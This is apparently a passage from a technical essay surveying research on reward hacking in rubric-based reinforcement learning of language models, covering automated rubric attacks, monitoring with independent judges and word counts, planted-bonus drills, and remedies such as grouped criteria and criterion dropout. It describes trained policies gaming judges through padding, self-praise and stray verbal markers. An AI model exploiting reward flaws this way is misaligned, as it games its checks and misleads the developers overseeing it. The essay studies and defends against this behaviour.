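The same test would suit a depth reward. In the reply about the job offer, someone could replace the £10 an hour with "the very hours that make money worth having" and see whether the score falls. Counting how often the policy uses each marker before training also helps, since Lyu and colleagues found that policies first exploit tricks that are both common and well rewarded.

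The weakness of the method is that somebody has to think of the marker. Nobody at OpenAI would have thought of adding a goblin.

### Searching for weak criteria automatically

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for replies that game a rubric. An attacker model writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model scores the reply, and if it gets full marks, a quality judge checks that the defect is real and important. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The new rubric is kept only if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

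In one example, a rubric checks only whether a reply names the capital of France, so a reply that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. If a rubric lists only tone faults, an attacker might avoid them all by submitting a reply as short as "Water less."

The team tested the rubrics by using them to choose the better of two replies. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt, 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, so having it write actual bad replies helped. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, although some margins were tiny.

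The evidence that this prevents gaming is indirect. The trained policies kept their lead when the evaluation adjusted for length and formatting, but the team didn't report whether the training score diverged from an independent one. In the main tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite served as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a defect it couldn't recognise would survive every round. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher than with the directly written rubrics on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, but only about four points higher on two sets of chat replies. Judging tone is closer to judging chat replies, and language models of the previous generation were poor at recognising dismissive ones.

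### Watching the training run

During training, the developer needs a second judge whose scores don't affect it. In their study of Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score every training reply. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, score the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

Changes in the gap between the judges matter more than its size. A strict judge consistently gives lower scores than a lenient one, so a gap of 29 points may be harmless. But a constant difference in strictness can't explain the medical run, where one judge's scores fell while the other's rose and the gap reached 44 points. The second judge's scores could still be misleading if it penalizes some feature that became more common, such as headings, so someone should read a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree.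 Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and self-internalization gap are further warning signs for rubric-based rewards.

Two judges can also share a bias, in which case both scores rise together. For tone, the developer should check the second judge against trained human raters before relying on it.

Counting words doesn't require a judge. At each checkpoint, the policy answers a fixed set of messages, and a program compares the frequency of each word, opening phrase and closing question with its frequency in the untrained policy's answers. The set should include messages to which the tone reward doesn't apply, because OpenAI found mentions of goblins spreading in those answers too.

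The counts need a large sample. If a word appears in one reply in 1,000, 10,000 replies contain about 10 uses, and a 175% rise, like the first one OpenAI found for "goblin", brings that to about 27. If the developer tests 10,000 words at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will seem to have changed by chance, so the developer should check the biggest changes on fresh replies. A program can find verbal habits this way that nobody predicted, but a person still has to decide whether they are harmful.

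### Planting a fault to test the monitoring

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it's hard to tell whether a monitor caught it in time. Wang and colleagues, who trained the policy that learned to praise itself, solved this by planting a flaw in the reward. Their environment, CHERRL (June 2026), includes a planted bonus worth 0.5, which the researchers record separately from the rubric score.

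They planted a bonus for one feature at a time in instruction-following and health tasks: self-praise, blessings, particular words or a fixed format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in instruction-following and the format in health answers, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them there.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset by tracking the average bonus and the share of top-scoring replies with the feature. An average bonus of 0.10 means a fifth of all replies received the bonus. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, from a bonus of 0.08 and a share of 15% up to 0.12 and 30%. For each pair, they found the first step at which both measures had passed their thresholds. They used the step that came up most often as the official onset.

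The earliest onset was step 68, for blessings in health answers. In five runs, the 12 answers fell within 46 steps of each other. In the sixth, where the policy learned the format slowly, they spanned 142 steps, so a single onset step is less meaningful for that run.

Five of the authors also labelled 120 replies from before, around and after the onsets, without knowing which period each reply came from. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90. The authors had practised on examples, and the sample included very clear cases, both of which raise agreement. The result still suggests that people can recognise a marker consistently once someone has defined it, even if they can't agree about originality.

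The team then tested automated detectors that were given the messages, replies, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. Their own detector is a language model that can run code, compare early and late replies and narrow down when a habit began. The best version found the gaming in all six runs and missed the official onsets by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the slow format run, where its estimate was still within the range of the 12 answers. General coding agents also found all six cases, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps.

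A simpler monitor read three replies at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed all three cases in the health runs, including the self-praise. Showing it the scores didn't help. A single self-praising reply may not look suspicious until someone compares it with what the policy wrote 200 steps earlier.

These results are promising, but the detectors were tested only on finished runs, so the results don't show that they could catch gaming in time to stop a run. The main comparison also includes only runs with gaming, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Each run had one strong bonus, whereas a real judge may have several weak biases at once. A developer could still use the method as a drill by adding a small bonus for modest openings to a trial run and seeing whether anyone on the team notices.

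### Blind comparisons after training

After training, people should compare the new policy's replies with the old one's, in random order and without seeing the rubric. The first question should be general, such as "Which reply would you rather have received?", because raters asked only about tone could miss a loss of useful advice. Questions about condescension or depth can follow. Some raters should also read ten or twenty replies from each model in a row, because they can't tell from a single pair that a model overuses a phrase.

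The number of comparisons depends on how large a difference the developer wants to detect. If a share *p* of raters prefer the new policy, the usual approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 60% preference, the formula gives about 190 comparisons.

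That assumes raters always choose the reply they would prefer on careful reading. The earlier estimate from Anthropic's data is that they do so only 75.5% of the time, which makes a 60% preference appear as 55%. The difference from 50% is then half as large, so the developer needs about four times as many comparisons.

| True preference for the new policy | Comparisons needed, no slips | Preference observed, with slips | Comparisons needed, with slips |
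|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 55% | 780 |
| 70% | 50 | 60% | 190 |
| 80% | 20 | 65% | 85 |

Each comparison should use a different message. Having three people vote on each pair would reduce the number of pairs needed from 780 to about 400, but would take 1,200 judgments. If replies are cheap and raters are expensive, it's better to use more messages.

### When only language models have compared the writing

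*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two LLM judges instead of people for its blind comparisons. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy.

Across 300 pairs, one judge never picked the untrained model and the other picked it four times. This is too consistent to be noise. Even if the trained model always wrote better, a judge that erred at random a third of the time would have picked the untrained model about 100 times. Both judges must have responded to something systematic, which could be better writing or a marker that they both favor.

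The paper's science results show that a blind preference can hide an answer's faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained policy there too. But when asked separately whether each answer was free of repetition and unhelpful material, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. Presumably it preferred the trained answers because they were more complete, despite their length.

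There is some reason to believe the writing improved. The policy was a small model with plenty of room to improve, and its average score on four general questions about focus, context, repetition and certainty rose by 16 points. But DeepSeek also answered those questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how many readers would notice or welcome the change. If 80% of careful readers preferred the trained policy, a test with about 85 human comparisons would probably detect that preference.

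### Requiring criteria to hold together

If the tests reveal gaming, the developer can change how the criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric (September 2026), which sorts a checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the reply meets all its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here *q_i* is 1 if the reply has a required quality or avoids a listed fault, and 0 otherwise. *W_k* is the total weight of group *k*. Multiplying the *q_i* means one failure reduces the group's credit to zero.

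The two replies about the job offer tied at 0.6 under a weighted sum. Grouping the same five criteria can break the tie in either direction:

| Criteria that must hold together | Plain reply | List reply |
|---|---|---|
| New calculation, money against time, no generic advice (6 points); other considerations, next step (4 points) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New calculation, no generic advice (4 points); money against time, other considerations, next step (6 points) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

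The grouping, like the weights, is therefore a judgment about what matters. In ProRubric, a language model makes that judgment once for each prompt before training. It rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause stating what voids the credit, such as delaying urgent care. For tone, a failure clause could void the credit for useful advice whenever the reply talks down to the user.

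The main experiment trained a medical policy three times with each reward. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, which were not used in training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
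| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points that the weighted sum lost, and coverage rose as well, but it still scored 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. It still adds the groups' scores together, so a policy can gain by writing more. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the weighted-sum policy produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric policy met both, but still wrote 5,300 characters.

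The table also shows that strict grouping isn't essential. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did equally well, as did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit (36.3). In science, though, the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Shorter answers alone didn't restore appropriateness.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced all these scores, but the size of the loss depends on the judge. A judge from the same family as the training judge gave appropriateness scores of 78.0 for the untrained model, 69.8 for the weighted sum and 75.9 for ProRubric. DeepSeek's labels agreed with physicians' labels nearly as well as the physicians' labels agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), which supports its use for comparing methods. But in blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek mostly chose the ProRubric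 policy over the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80% of decided pairs.

A much simpler fix worked nearly as well as grouping. The researchers added the same criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. This criterion resembles what the physicians checked, so some gain was likely. It mainly penalised padding, since deleting an answer's key sentence made the judge only slightly more likely to fail the answer.

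Grouping questions has drawbacks for tone. If a judge is right about each of five questions 90% of the time, independently, a faultless reply passes all five only 59% of the time. All-or-nothing credit also produces more ties. When the researchers put the whole medical checklist into a single group, all the replies received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets that the algorithm compared, so it had nothing to learn from those sets.

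### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can rely on a trick when the same criterion rewards it at every step. Rubric Dropout, by Yang and colleagues (August 2026), makes such tricks less reliable by leaving a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. The same remaining criteria apply to every reply to a message, so the comparison stays fair. At least three criteria always remain, and evaluation uses the full set.

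The table gives the independent judge's scores for the largest policy they trained.

| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average late in training | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average late in training | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly reduced the decline after the peak but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

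Nearly all these figures come from single training runs. The one exception is a smaller medical policy trained with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a repeat. Without dropout, it scored 23.2 late in training, so the first run's three-point gain did not recur. The science gains for the largest policy are big enough to take more seriously, but the medical gains could easily be luck.

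Dropout also works poorly when two criteria measure nearly the same thing, because if only one is dropped, the other can still reward the trick. With independent 50% dropout, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, so both are absent half the time. This improved late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout. The largest gain comes from comparing the later runs of that same smaller medical policy, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than a point.

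In the tone codebook, a modest opening might satisfy several questions at once, so dropping two of the five would barely reduce the reward for it. Dropout also cannot add a missing criterion or correct a judge who likes the opening.

### Sub-scores that fall while the total rises

A model's total score can rise during training while its score on one quality falls. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat replies into five areas: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During training with a weighted sum of the scores, the total kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight for style, fell steadily. When the researchers removed the part of each area's score that could be predicted from the other areas,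 the score for factual reliability fell too.

They blame unequal weights. If content has nine times the weight of tone, a policy can neglect tone and still do well. Their remedy, published in October 2026, compares replies to the same message separately in each area. It converts each score to a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, then averages the areas equally. An invented example with three replies shows the effect:

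| | Content | Tone | Weighted sum (9 to 1) | Standardised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Second reply | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Third reply | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.97 |

The weighted sum favours the first reply, while the new method favours the second, which is reasonably good at both.

On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, the average score late in training was 67.4 with the weighted sum, 69.5 with the better version of Rubric Dropout and 72.5 with the new method. In medicine, where the weights were already more balanced, the new method and dropout were about equal. Replies at the end of the chat run averaged 4,496 in length instead of 5,180. Conciseness and style still declined, but less than before.

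Standardising the scores is essential. Averaging the raw area scores gave 64.8, worse than the weighted sum, because areas with widely spread scores dominated the average. But standardising magnifies a judge's mistakes. If eight replies all have an acceptable tone and the judge wrongly fails one, that reply lands 2.6 standard deviations below average for tone. The results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

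Xia and colleagues also tried to capture what their rubrics missed by adding the score of a reward model trained on general preferences, after removing the part that the rubric areas already predicted. The chat score on Arena-Hard rose to 79.6. Most of that gain came from the preference model, which scored 77.1 without any rubric. For chat, the preference model did much better than the rubrics, which are supposed to improve on such models. However, Arena-Hard relies on an LLM judge, which may have the same biases as the preference model.

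A developer who rewards tone can use the diagnosis without adopting the remedy by separately plotting the score for each of the five tone questions and each measure of usefulness during training.

### Limiting drift and stopping early

Some developers keep the reward unchanged and limit how far the policy can move from the starting model, usually with a penalty. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this penalty prevented most of the damage only when it was strong enough to also prevent most of the learning. With the weighted sum and the strongest penalty, appropriateness was 49.3, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points over the untrained model instead of 5.5. Weaker penalties reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness.

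A moderate penalty worked better with ProRubric, giving 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. This is one of the better compromises in the paper, and it suggests that limiting drift is more useful when the reward is less faulty.

Stopping early can work if the developer can see when quality peaks. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, a developer who stopped each medical run at its best point would have gained almost nothing from dropout, since the peaks were 31.2 and 31.5, but finding those peaks required the expensive judge.

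The peak can also come very early in training. In a repeat of the ProRubric experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, more than 60% of its total decline. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50. The weighted-sum policy was already past its peak at the first saved checkpoint, and its coverage score would not have revealed the decline.

### Prompts and chosen examples

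A developer may not need a reward for some qualities of tone. When Wang and colleagues instructed their small policy to include the features they had planted, it produced blessings in 98.7% of 300 trials and self-praise in 95%. An instruction can presumably also remove self-praise, and the developer can edit the instruction the same day if it has side effects. But this test measured only whether a feature was present, and an instruction to be deep may produce only the vocabulary of depth, as the contemplative prompts sometimes did.

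Another option is to train the policy to imitate good replies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this with a published set of examples, each the best of six replies according to a rubric. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas every rubric-based reward had lowered it. Coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Choosing the best of six replies optimizes for the rubric score much less than hundreds of training steps do, because a trick can be selected only if it already appears in one of six ordinary replies.

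The comparison isn't entirely fair, since some of imitation's benefit may come from the skill of the model that wrote the examples. A larger policy trained on the examples also lost 12 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas training with the rubric-based rewards raised the score by about seven.

For non-egoic tone, trained raters could choose the examples the model learns from. At seven minutes per text, checking 500 replies would take about 58 hours, far less than labelling enough pairs to train a reward model. The raters would have to check the advice as well as the tone, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also learned from examples and made more factual mistakes.
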